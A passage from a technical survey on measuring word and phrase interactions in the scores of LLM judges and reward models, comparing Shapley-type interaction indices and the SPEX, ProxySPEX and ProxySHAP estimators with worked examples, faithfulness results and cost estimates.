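$$\Phi^k_S=\begin{cases}I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) & \text{if } |S|=k\\[4pt]\Phi^{k-1}_S+B_{k-|S|}\displaystyle\sum_{\substack{K\subseteq N\setminus S\\|K|=k-|S|}}I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S\cup K) & \text{if } |S|<k\end{cases}$$

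The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, with B₁ = −1/2 and B₂ = 1/6. At order two, each pair's score is its Shapley interaction, and each part's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the pairwise interactions that involve it.

### Faith-Shap as a least-squares fit

The Shapley value is also the best additive fit to the judge's scores under the weighting that KernelSHAP uses. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend this fit to groups. They look for numbers e, one for each group of up to k parts, that minimise

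$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq S\\|T|\le k}}e_T\Bigr)^2$$

Here μ(S) is the KernelSHAP weight, and the prediction for a masked text is the sum of the numbers for all the groups it still contains. As before, the fit must match the scores of pure filler and the full text exactly, so the numbers add up to the total. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other weighting gives an index with linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. In terms of Möbius coefficients, the solution is

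$$e_S=m(S)+(-1)^{k-|S|}\,\frac{|S|}{k+|S|}\binom{k}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{T\supset S\\|T|>k}}\frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\,m(T)$$

Each group starts with its own coefficient, and the rest of the formula distributes the effects of groups too large for the explanation among the groups it allows. The same regression gives the Faith-Banzhaf index if all masked versions are weighted equally and no score has to match exactly. This index satisfies a version of 2-efficiency, but its values need not add up to the score.

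### The indices on one sentence

The concession game is a hard test for an order-two explanation because it has no pairwise effects, only the separate effects of −2, 0 and 2 and a three-way effect of 1.5. The indices give:

| | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot clause | −1.5 | −1.625 | −2 | −2.25 |
| "but" | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.25 |
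| acting clause | 2.5 | 2.375 | 2 | 1.75 |
| each of the three pairs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| sum of all six numbers | 3.75 | 3.375 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each pair has two possible contexts. Its derivative is 0 without the third part and 1.5 with it. The Shapley interaction index gives each context a weight of ½, so each pair gets 0.75. The single parts add up to 1.5 and the three pairs add 2.25, so the total is 3.75, well above the sentence's score of 1.5.

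For Shapley-Taylor, the formula gives ⅔ × (0/1 + 1.5/2) = 0.5. This is the triple's effect divided equally among three pairs.

To calculate the Faith-Shap values by hand, we change each separate effect by a and assign b to each pair. The separate effects add up to 0 and the prediction for the full text must equal 1.5, so 3a + 3b = 1.5. The prediction is then off by a for each text with one part, and by 2a + b = a + 0.5 for each text with two. With three parts, all six of these texts have the same weight, so the best fit minimises a² + (a + 0.5)², which gives a = −0.25 and b = 0.75. The closed formula gives the same values by adding −1/6 of the triple's effect to each single part and ½ of it to each pair. The n-Shapley values are also the same in this example. The plot clause, for instance, gets −1.5 − ½(0.75 + 0.75) = −2.25. The two methods can differ when a text has effects that involve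 four or more parts.

All four columns give the pairs a positive number, although any two parts without the third score exactly the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley interaction of 0.75 between the plot clause and "but" is correct as an average over contexts. The two interact only when the acting clause is also present, so 0.75 is not an effect they have on their own.

Faith-Shap also gives "but" a negative number, although adding "but" never lowers the score in this game. However, its predictions have a lower total squared error, 0.375 compared with 0.75 for Shapley-Taylor. Faith-Shap's predictions are off by 0.25 on six of the masked versions, while Shapley-Taylor's are exact on the single-part texts and off by 0.5 on each of the three two-part texts.

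Dhamdhere and colleagues use a similar example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ with all inputs present, to argue for their index. Each input should get 1, they say, and the three pairs should share c. Shapley-Taylor does exactly this, but the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. Subtracting the interactions from the Shapley values, as n-Shapley values do at order two, restores the total but can make the single credits negative. (They give those credits as 1 − c/3, but their own formula yields 1 − c/6, so the credits become negative when c exceeds 6, not 3.)

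### Where each index goes wrong

Tsai and colleagues answer with an example in which Shapley-Taylor does badly. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two, so a person alone produces nothing. A team of s people produces s, minus 0.1 for each pair in the team, because some pairs do not cooperate. They argue that a sensible explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about −0.1.

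| | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |

The pair's derivatives explain why the three indices give it three different signs. With nobody else present, the derivative is 1.9, because the two people can start the task together. It is −1.1 with one other person present and −0.1 with any number from two to nine. The Shapley interaction index gives all ten sizes equal weight, so it is zero, since 1.9 − 1.1 − 8 × 0.1 = 0. Shapley-Taylor fixes each person's credit at the solo score of 0, which leaves the total of 5.5 to be divided among 55 pairs. If the penalty per pair doubles to 0.2, the full team produces 0 and every Shapley-Taylor value is zero, although most smaller teams still produce something.

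Text judges could behave similarly. A judge might give the same low score to any single clause surrounded by filler because the text does not look like a review. Shapley-Taylor would then give every clause zero credit and assign the whole verdict to pairs. The earlier example suits Faith-Shap because only the scores of single people are unusual, and Shapley-Taylor relies heavily on those scores. In the concession game, however, the separate effects are sound and Faith-Shap distorts them.

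A majority vote is a harder case. Suppose a judge accepts a claim, scoring it 1, if at least two of three pieces of evidence are present. Any two pieces are complementary when the third is missing, with a derivative of 1, and redundant when it is present, with a derivative of −1. The Shapley interaction averages these to zero for every pair, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a failure. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ⅓ and each single piece 0, which they find more intuitive because no piece has an effect alone.

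At order two, Faith-Shap gives each piece ⅓ and each pair 0, as if the judge added up the evidence. Yet it predicts the masked scores better than Shapley-Taylor does. Faith-Shap is off by ⅓ when one or two pieces are present, while Shapley-Taylor is right for one piece but predicts ⅓ instead of 1 for two. A pairwise score of zero can therefore result from two strong interactions that cancel, just as a Shapley value of zero can result from two strong effects that cancel.

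### An early illustration on film reviews

Tsai and colleagues also compared the indices on real text. The judge was a BERT classifier with 82% accuracy that read the first two sentences of a film review and gave the probability that the review was positive. They estimated the indices from 4,000 shortened versions of each review, made by deleting words rather than masking them. The results illustrate how the indices behave but are not evidence about judges in general, because the classifier is much older and simpler than current LLM judges and the paper shows only a handful of selected reviews.

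One review reads "I still remember watching Satya for the first time. I was completely blown away." The classifier gave it a 99.4% probability of being positive. The pair "blown, away" ranked highest among the pairs on all three indices:

| | "blown, away" | Next largest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.293 | "remember, blown", −0.158 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.345 | "the, first", 0.191 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.318 | "was, remember", 0.237 |

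The paper's main text gives the Faith-Shap score as 0.283. In Faith-Shap's full list, which also includes single words, the pair comes second to "remember", at 0.337. The positive interaction fits the idiom, since neither word expresses much enthusiasm without the other. "Blown" gets 0.146 alone, so the classifier did not treat the words purely as a unit.

The indices agree much less on the weaker pairs, partly because their definitions differ and partly because their estimation methods do. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap with a LASSO regression, which removes small effects, and estimated the other two indices by sampling random word orders. The review has only 14 words, so scoring all 16,384 versions would have removed the sampling error.

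The negative interaction between "remember" and "blown" may come partly from the probability scale, since the score was already close to 1.

Another review in the paper's appendix contains the sentence "I have Never forgot this movie". Faith-Shap gives −0.163 to "never", −0.254 to "forgot" and 0.818 to the pair. In a third review, whose writer rented a film for entertainment and "got a headache instead", it gives −0.205 to "headache", −0.321 to "instead" and 0.252 to the pair. Both interactions are positive, but for different reasons. "Never" reverses "forgot", which makes the phrase praise. "Headache" and "instead" overlap as complaints, so together they lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects.

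### Choosing an index

Sarpong and Commey argue that choosing an attribution method means choosing which axioms to keep, and the same is true of choosing an interaction index. The indices discussed here all satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry, so the choice depends mostly on whether the values must sum to the total and which contexts should count.

The differences between contexts grow with the length of the text. In a text of 20 parts, a pair has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible contexts. The formulas give these weights to the two extremes:

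| Index for a pair | Weight when all other parts are masked | Weight when all other parts are present |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 100% | 0% |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 10% | 0.5% |
| Shapley interaction | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| Derivative in the full text | 0% | 100% |

The Banzhaf index depends almost entirely on texts with about half their parts missing. This is reasonable if the judge handles such texts well, but they can be the strangest inputs. The Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to nearly empty texts.

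An editor who wants to know how two phrases interact in the finished text should use the derivative in the full text, which Fujimoto and colleagues call the external interaction index. It needs only four scores, however long the text is: the full text, the text without the first phrase, the text without the second, and the text without both. In the concession game, the index is 1.5 for every pair. This value also includes the triple's effect, but it correctly describes what happens when someone edits the sentence.

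If an explanation's numbers must add up, Shapley-Taylor is the better choice when the separate effects are meaningful and should stay intact, and Faith-Shap is better for predicting the judge's scores on masked texts. The Shapley interaction index can be used to rank pairs by their average interaction without dividing up the score, and its values stay the same at every order. The shapiq library offers these and other indices, and lists whether each one generalises the Shapley value or the Banzhaf value. Since the choice of index can change the sign of a result, an interaction score should be reported with the index, its order, the filler and the score's scale.

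### Choosing an order

Raising the order to three solves the problem in the concession game. Under the n-Shapley formula, the triple gets 1.5, each pair goes from 0.75 to 0.75 − ½ × 1.5 = 0, and the plot clause goes from −2.25 to −2.25 + ⅙ × 1.5 = −2. "But" and the acting clause return to 0 and 2 in the same way, so all the values now equal the Möbius coefficients.

In a longer sentence, however, the same problem can reappear one level up. Suppose a verdict depends on four parts that add 1 to the score only when all of them are present. Faith-Shap gives these numbers at each order:

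| Order | Each single part | Each pair | Each triple | All four | Largest error on a masked version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | – | – | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | – | – | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.5 | – | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Predictions improve at every step, but the credits become more misleading until the last step. At order three, each triple gets half the effect, although no triple has an effect without the fourth part. The false credits for pairs and triples have opposite signs, so they nearly cancel in the predictions. A good fit to masked scores is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has identified the right groups. Shapley-Taylor keeps the smaller groups at zero but still gives false credit to the largest groups allowed, with each pair getting ⅙ at order two and each triple ¼ at order three.

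The misallocation ends when the order of the index is at least the size of the largest interaction in the text. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap then all agree and return the exact effects. They prove this for functions of numerical features, but the formulas above give the same result for any masked text, because there are no nonzero Möbius coefficients above that order to redistribute.

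It is hard to know when an order is high enough, but one check is to compute the next order and see whether the existing numbers change. In the concession game, the n-Shapley credit for the plot clause goes from −1.5 at order one to −2.25 at order two, then to −2 at order three. The change at order three comes from an interaction that the pairs could not represent.

Bordt and von Luxburg also propose measuring the average size of the interacting groups, weighted by the absolute size of their effects over a dataset. For the concession game alone, this average is (2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1.5 × 3)/5.5 ≈ 1.5. The game has no pairwise effects, so an average below two does not show that pairs are enough. The size of the largest group with a substantial effect is a safer measure.

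Higher orders also require more computation and more accurate scores. A text of 20 parts has 210 single parts and pairs, but 1,350 groups of up to three parts. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common sampling method and finds that, from pairs upwards, a bound on the method's variance grows by a factor of n, the number of parts in the text, with each part added to the group.

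Noise in the scores can create interactions too. Bordt and von Luxburg tested functions with a single interaction of three or seven features, using estimated values of v. With too few samples, false effects appeared in smaller groups of features. More samples removed them for the three-feature function, whereas the seven-feature interaction could be detected but not measured precisely. The same could happen with an LLM judge that gives different scores on repeated runs, so a small high-order effect means little unless it exceeds the variation between runs.

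## Finding interactions in long texts

Interactions are as easy to define in a long text as in a short one, but measuring them takes far more computation. A text with n parts has 2ⁿ masked versions that a judge could score, and the number of groups of d parts grows roughly as n^d.

| | 20-word sentence | 300-word response |
|---|---|---|
| Masked versions | 1,048,576 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Pairs | 190 | 44,850 |
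| Triples | 1,140 | 4,455,100 |
| Groups of four | 4,845 | 331 million |
| Groups of five | 15,504 | 19.6 billion |

A small classifier that takes 10 milliseconds per version could score every version of the sentence in about three hours. No computer could score every version of the response, so an analyst has to work from a sample of masks.

Thies and colleagues describe the two standard ways to estimate interactions from a sample. SHAP-IQ reuses every score in the estimate for every group, which is fast but imprecise. KernelSHAP-IQ fits a weighted regression with one term for each group. It is more accurate, but a 300-word response has 45,150 single words and pairs, and an ordinary regression needs at least that many masks to determine their coefficients.

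Another option is to use fewer, larger parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies five components of the scaffolding around an AI agent and scores all 32 combinations, so it needs no approximation. The same method would work for a five-paragraph response, although it could not locate an interaction within a paragraph.

Three recent methods, SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP, can keep individual words as the parts. They all rely on most groups having almost no effect.

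### Scores as sums of parity terms

SPEX, from Kang and colleagues, uses a Fourier transform. This is another exact way to rewrite the value function, with one term for each group of parts T:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(S)$$

A masked text's score is the sum of the Fourier coefficients F(T), each taken with a plus sign if the text keeps an even number of T's parts and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. In the "never fails" game, filler scores 0, each word alone scores −1 and the phrase scores 2. This gives F = −0.5 for each word, 1 for the pair and 0 for the empty group, so the terms for the full phrase add up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. A word's Banzhaf value is −2F, which is 1 here, and the pair's Banzhaf interaction is 4F, which is 4.

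SPEX assumes that the coefficients are sparse (nearly all are close to zero) and of low degree (the large ones involve only a few parts). *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, provides separate evidence for sparsity. It measured interactions in language models and found that only a small fraction were relatively large.

### How SPEX works

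SPEX fixes all its masks in advance. In the setting Kang and colleagues use most, it draws eight random sets of words from a 300-word text, each containing about half the words. Each of the 256 ways to choose among these sets, including choosing none of them, defines a mask. To build the mask, SPEX starts with every word replaced by filler, then goes through the chosen sets one at a time, switching each word in the set from masked to kept or from kept to masked.

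Transforming the 256 scores then produces 256 sums, or bins. Each Fourier coefficient falls into exactly one bin, depending on whether its group shares an odd or an even number of words with each of the eight sets. If 100 coefficients are large, about two thirds of them are the only large one in their bin. SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent collections of sets, so about 97% of the large coefficients are the only large one in their bin at least once.

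To find which group produced a bin's total, SPEX rescores the masks with certain words switched. Switching a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains it, and switching two words of the same group restores the sign. Suppose that the text has eight words, numbered from 000 to 111 in binary, and that a bin contains the coefficient of one word. Switching all words whose first digit is 1 reverses the coefficient's sign only if that word's first digit is 1. Doing the same separately for the second and third digits gives the rest of the word's number.

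Three signs are not enough to identify a pair of words, because words 001 and 100 together produce the same signs as word 101. SPEX therefore takes longer switching patterns from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications. These patterns distinguish small groups even if noise has reversed some of the signs. In the basic version of the decoder, the group's size plus the number of wrong signs can be at most five, so SPEX can identify a triple when two signs are wrong.

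After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the bins it falls into in all three collections. This can leave another coefficient alone in its bin, so SPEX keeps searching until it finds no new coefficients. The sum of the recovered terms is the surrogate, a formula that predicts the judge's score for any mask. An analyst can calculate any of the usual indices from it.

For a 300-word text, SPEX needs 45 switching patterns plus the original masks, or 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 scores, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ needed to score every version. This number grows slowly with length, reaching 43,008 for texts of 1,000 to 2,000 words. SPEX is wasteful for very short texts. It needs 21,504 scores for 14 words, while scoring every version takes only 16,384.

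### Noise and the choice of basis

An earlier algorithm searched for sparse Möbius coefficients in a similar way. Kang and colleagues report that it fails in practice because small variations in the scores become large errors in the coefficients.

The Möbius coefficient of a five-word group adds and subtracts 32 scores. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the coefficient's error has a standard deviation of √32 σ ≈ 5.7σ, and scoring more masks of other words does nothing to reduce it. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all masks. With 35,328 random masks, the judge's noise contributes an error of only about 0.005σ. Even after multiplying by 32 to get the five-way Banzhaf interaction, the error is about 0.17σ. (Sampling adds some error of its own, because the other coefficients do not cancel exactly.)

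However, the Möbius form is sometimes simpler than the Fourier form. If four words add 1 to the score only when all four are present, the Möbius form has one nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. The Fourier form has 16 coefficients of size 1/16, one for every subset of the four words, including the empty one. A judge with many such conditions would look sparse in the Möbius form and much less sparse in the Fourier form.

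### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy finding

SPEX still requires tens of thousands of scores. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) produces equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many. It replaces the coded masks with masks chosen uniformly at random, then fits gradient-boosted trees to predict the judge's score from the list of kept words. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

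The method computes each tree's Fourier coefficients from the bottom up. Suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails". In the branch without "never", the score is 0 without "fails" and −1 with it, so the average is −0.5 and half the difference, subtracting the score with the word from the score without it, is 0.5. In the branch with "never", the scores are −1 and 2, so the average is 0.5 and half the difference is −1.5. Taking averages and half-differences again, this time across the two branches, gives coefficients of 0 for the empty group, −0.5 for each word and (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1 for the pair, as before.

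ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest. In the sentiment and image-caption tests, about 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. A final regression on the original scores can adjust the sizes of the retained coefficients.

Boosted trees suit this task because they build large interactions from smaller ones. A tree usually splits on "fails" below "never" only if "never" already helped to predict the score. Butler and colleagues therefore checked whether the subsets of groups with large coefficients tend to have large coefficients too. To compute their *direct subset rate*, they take the k groups with the largest coefficients, remove one member at a time from each, and score each group by the fraction of the resulting smaller groups that are also in the top k. The rate is the average score. If the top four groups are the empty group, {1},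 {2} and {1, 3}, the first three score 1 and the last scores ½, because {1} is on the list and {3} is not, so the rate is 7/8.

The rate was consistently above 80% in 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-caption task. In a related test, a top group could nearly always be built one member at a time, with each intermediate group also on the list.

This finding helps in designing a search, but it is weaker evidence about language than it may seem. Single words score 1 whenever the empty group is on the list, which raises the average. More importantly, Fourier coefficients can form a hierarchy when the underlying effects do not. In the four-word condition above, no smaller group of words has an effect, yet all 16 coefficients are the same size, so the direct subset rate is 100%. In the concession game, each pair has a Fourier coefficient of the same size as the triple's, although no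 pair has a joint effect against filler. The samples also came only from cases that SPEX had fitted with an R² above 0.9, and the judges were a small sentiment classifier and an image-text model.

The trees do worse when the interactions have no hierarchy. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function built from ten parity terms of five parts each, with no smaller terms. A text judge is unlikely to behave this way, because its score would have to depend on whether the text contained an odd or even number of certain words.

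### ProxySHAP and the residual correction

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, also fits boosted trees but skips the Fourier step. A masked text reaches a leaf only if it keeps certain words and lacks certain others. Each leaf therefore acts as a simple game whose interactions have a closed formula, and adding these up over all the leaves gives the exact index for the tree.

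For "never fails", the joint effect adds the score of 2 from the leaf where both words are present, subtracts the scores of −1 from the two leaves with only one word, and adds 0 from the empty leaf, giving 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A group gets zero unless all its members appear on a single path from the root to a leaf, which rules out most groups immediately. Extracting effects this way was usually from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than going through Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as 4^d with tree depth d. ProxySHAP also keeps small effects that ProxySPEX would prune.

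An exact index for the tree is still only an approximation for the judge. Because the indices are linear, the judge's interactions equal the tree's interactions plus those of the residual, meaning the tree's errors:

$$I(v)=I(\hat v)+I(v-\hat v)$$

ProxySHAP can estimate the residual with the SHAP-IQ method, reusing the masks it has already scored. A bound on this method's variance grows by a factor of n for each part added to a group beyond a pair, because some rare masks have large weights.

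ProxySHAP's sampling scheme makes every length of masked text equally likely. Because there are far more triples than pairs, a mask that keeps only a particular triple is much less likely to be drawn than one that keeps only a particular pair. To compensate, the estimate multiplies the error on each mask by the inverse of the mask's probability and by the mask's weight in the index. In a text with 100 parts, the multiplier for the mask that keeps only the group in question is 101 for a single part, 5,050 for a pair and 166,650 for a triple.

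If the tree is off by 0.1 on one such mask in a sample of 10,000, that mask alone shifts the estimate by 0.001 for a single part, 0.05 for a pair and 1.67 for a triple. The estimates for about 100 of the 161,700 triples would shift by this much, and those triples would probably top a ranking by size.

Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for texts with fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of masks is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of parts and k is the highest order of interaction. For a 300-word response split into words, this means far more than 300 masks for pairs and far more than 90,000 for triples. In their tests on tabular data, the correction improved estimates for pairs with up to 90 features, but worsened estimates for triples above 30 features, even with many masks. Without the correction, adding masks does not guarantee that the estimates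 will converge on the true interactions, because the trees may never fit the judge perfectly.

### How well the explanations predict scores

These studies usually measure faithfulness with R², computed on masks that the method has not seen:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S(\hat v(S)-v(S))^2}{\sum_S(v(S)-\bar v)^2}$$

Here v̂ is the surrogate and v̄ is the judge's average score. An R² of 1 means the surrogate predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average. R² has no lower limit.

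Kang and colleagues tested 160 film reviews, 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which require counting or arithmetic based on a paragraph. DistilBERT, a small classifier, judged the reviews. Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions, and the score was how likely it was to give its original answer after masking. Each text had 10,000 random test masks. The table shows average R² with the roughly 35,000 masks described above for mid-length texts, and with the corresponding numbers of masks for other lengths. The additive column gives the better of LIME and the Banzhaf value.

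| Text | Additive | Pairwise Faith-Banzhaf | SPEX | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 | −6.77 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | 0.48 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
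| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | −0.31 |

Including interactions improved the prediction in every row, but by very different amounts. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, pairs accounted for nearly all of the gain. For short HotpotQA texts, R² rose from 0.63 with pairs to 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four. This makes sense because an answer may need several sentences at once. On the longer DROP paragraphs, SPEX was only 0.04 better than an additive fit.

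SPEX found about 100 coefficients in reviews of 256 to 511 words, fewer than one per word. The count is low partly because the method's 256 bins cannot separate thousands of coefficients. The R² was 0.76, so about a quarter of the variation in scores is unexplained and could come from many small interactions.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which is 4,937 to 19,749 for 300 words. The inputs were reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and images with captions. For the images, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. For question answering, they used 8-billion-parameter Llama models according to the paper's main text, but a 3-billion-parameter one according to its appendix. ProxySPEX's faithfulness was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a LASSO fit to single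 parts, and the gap widened with more masks. SPEX matched LASSO only with the larger numbers of masks, so a plain additive fit can be the better choice when masks are few.

ProxySHAP has the least evidence on text. Only one of its 54 datasets is purely text, and it contains 14-word film reviews judged by DistilBERT, which are short enough to score exhaustively. The main results report error in the estimated interactions, which was generally lower for ProxySHAP than for ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by a wide margin. Thies and colleagues give R² only for CLIP, and their formula compares the surrogate with a prediction of zero instead of the average, so those figures can't be compared with the ones in the table.

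### Is R² a fair test of SHAP?

SHAP's R² of −17.31 looks disastrous, but the "never fails" game shows that a negative value does not require bad credits. Both words have a Shapley value of 1, and the best additive fit over all four masks also gives each word 1:

| Words kept | Judge's score | Filler score plus Shapley values | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| "never" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
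| "fails" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| R² | | −0.33 | 0.33 |

The two surrogates differ only in their starting constant. The Shapley surrogate has to match the judge's filler score and full score, so its average prediction over random masks is always halfway between them. If the judge's average is not at this midpoint, every prediction shifts by the difference.

Long texts make this worse. A random mask of a 1,000-word review almost always keeps between 468 and 532 words, so the test never includes pure filler or anything close to the full review. Scores for these half-empty reviews probably vary little, so even a modest shift can be many times larger than the variation. The number of masks may matter too, since 43,008 masks is only 20 to 40 per word for the longest reviews.

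In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) show that Shapley values depend only on the Fourier coefficients of groups with an odd number of parts. In the "never fails" game, the pair's coefficient could therefore take any value without changing either word's credit. R² counts the coefficients of all groups, so it penalises Shapley values for leaving out effects that they exclude by definition.

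The test shows that SHAP is bad at predicting scores on randomly masked texts, but not that it ranks words worse than LIME does or that the additive format lowers R² by 17 points. The loss in R² from the additive format is the gap between SPEX and the best additive fit, which was between 0.04 and 0.49 in the rows above. Butler and colleagues made this more demanding comparison by using LASSO as their baseline. A better test of SHAP would fit the constant separately, or delete a few words at a time from the full text.

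The requirement to match both ends also hurts interaction indices. Pairwise Faith-Shap had an average R² of −19.14 on short HotpotQA texts, compared with 0.63 for Faith-Banzhaf, which has no such requirement. A few extreme texts can dominate these averages because R² has no lower limit.

A high R² can be misleading too. In the concession game, the best additive fit has an R² of 0.94, because the three-way effect changes only one of the eight masked versions, the full sentence.

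### Tests on judges and reward models

None of the experiments above used a reward model or an LLM judge that grades responses. The closest case is a puzzle that Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini. In the puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and pulling a lever might strain the reader's muscles. The model had to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true, and it wrongly answered "false" about 92% of the time. The value function was the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". The same kind of difference could be used for any judge that gives a two-way verdict and whose token probabilities are available.

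SHAP attributed most of the failure to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction between those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the wording triggered the answer to the familiar version of the puzzle. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a follow-up that replaced words with synonyms instead of masking them. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is good evidence that "trolley" alone was not the problem. A control that replaced only "pulling" and "lever" would make it stronger, since those two words alone might have caused the failures.

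Research on current judges and reward models still tends to use additive credit. *MaxShapley* (2025) has GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 score how well different subsets of sources answer a question, then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the sources. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) trains a reward model on human preferences between chatbot responses, then explains the model with SHAP for response features and LIME for response tokens. Both set-ups already produce the kind of masked scores that interaction methods use, so measuring interactions would mostly require more masks.

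The budgets may not carry over to newer judges. A stronger judge may combine parts of a response that are further apart, which would add interactions. Alternatively, it may give nearly all half-masked responses the same low grade because they are damaged, in which case the masked scores would contain little information about the original verdict, whichever method was used to analyse them.

### The cost of an explanation

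Explaining one judgment takes a manageable amount of time and money. If each call takes 100 milliseconds and the calls run one after another, explaining a 300-word response takes about 8 minutes with ProxySPEX's smallest tested budget, 33 minutes with its largest and an hour with SPEX. Both methods can also run their calls in parallel. If each call has 1,000 input tokens, the three totals are roughly 5 million, 20 million and 35 million tokens, or $0.50, $2 and $3.50 at an illustrative price of $0.10 per million. Accurate Shapley values do not necessarily require fewer calls. Fumagalli and colleagues benchmarked estimators with about 100 masks per part, which would be 30,000 calls for this response.

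The judge's score for the same text can vary randomly. Naudot and colleagues point out that scoring each masked text several times gives more stable credits, but five repetitions require five times as many calls. Reusing one stored score per mask avoids the extra calls but leaves the variation unmeasured.

Training multiplies these figures by the number of responses. If a run passes once over 5,000 prompts with 16 responses each, the number that Gunjal and colleagues sampled per prompt, the judge has to score 80,000 responses.

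| What the judge scores | Calls per response | Calls for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Full response only | 1 | 80,000 |
| One chosen pair of spans, in the full text | 4 | 320,000 |
| All combinations of 5 spans | 32 | 2.6 million |
| All combinations of 10 sentences | 1,024 | 82 million |
| Words, ProxySPEX, smallest tested budget | 4,937 | 395 million |
| Words, ProxySPEX, largest tested budget | 19,749 | 1.6 billion |
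| Words, SPEX | 35,328 | 2.8 billion |

At 100 milliseconds per call, 395 million calls would take a single judge about 15 months, or about 11 hours with 1,000 copies running in parallel. That might be possible with a small reward model but would be hard to justify with a large LLM judge that writes out its reasoning before every grade.

Dividing each response into five or ten spans takes far fewer model calls and allows exact calculation. "Never fails" would then fall inside one span, so the interaction between its two words would no longer distort the credits, while a concession that runs across two sentences would still appear as an interaction between spans. A developer could also use the word-level methods only on a random sample of responses. Explaining 200 of the 80,000 with ProxySPEX's smallest budget would take just under a million calls, about 12 times as many as scoring the whole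 run once.

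## Crediting phrases, and what interaction scores reveal about language

SPEX and its successors return lists of interacting words. Other methods give a whole phrase its own score, or look for interactions inside the network. Researchers have also used interaction scores to ask whether language models combine words as grammar and idiom would suggest.

### The score of a phrase and its interaction

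A phrase's score is the effect of the whole phrase, and it can have the opposite sign from the interaction between its words. In the invented scores from earlier, "dull" and "boring" together score −2.5 but have an interaction of 1.5.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, argue that interactions are hard to read as attributions. In their example, "bad" and "awful" interact positively, and a reader who sees a positive number beside two negative words may take it for praise. The phrase score avoids that confusion, but it doesn't show whether the words depend on each other. For example, "The acting is superb" and "The script is clever" have a high joint score but no interaction.

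Archipelago, the method that Tsang and colleagues propose, uses interactions to find groups of words, then reports a phrase score for each group. It measures each pair's discrete derivative twice, once with all the other words masked and once with all of them present, and averages the squares. It then joins overlapping pairs into larger groups, so that no word belongs to two groups. Each group S receives the attribution v(S) − v(∅). For n words, the search takes n² + n + 2 runs of the model. That is 112 runs for ten words and about 90,000 for 300 words, the latter more than twice as many as SPEX needs.

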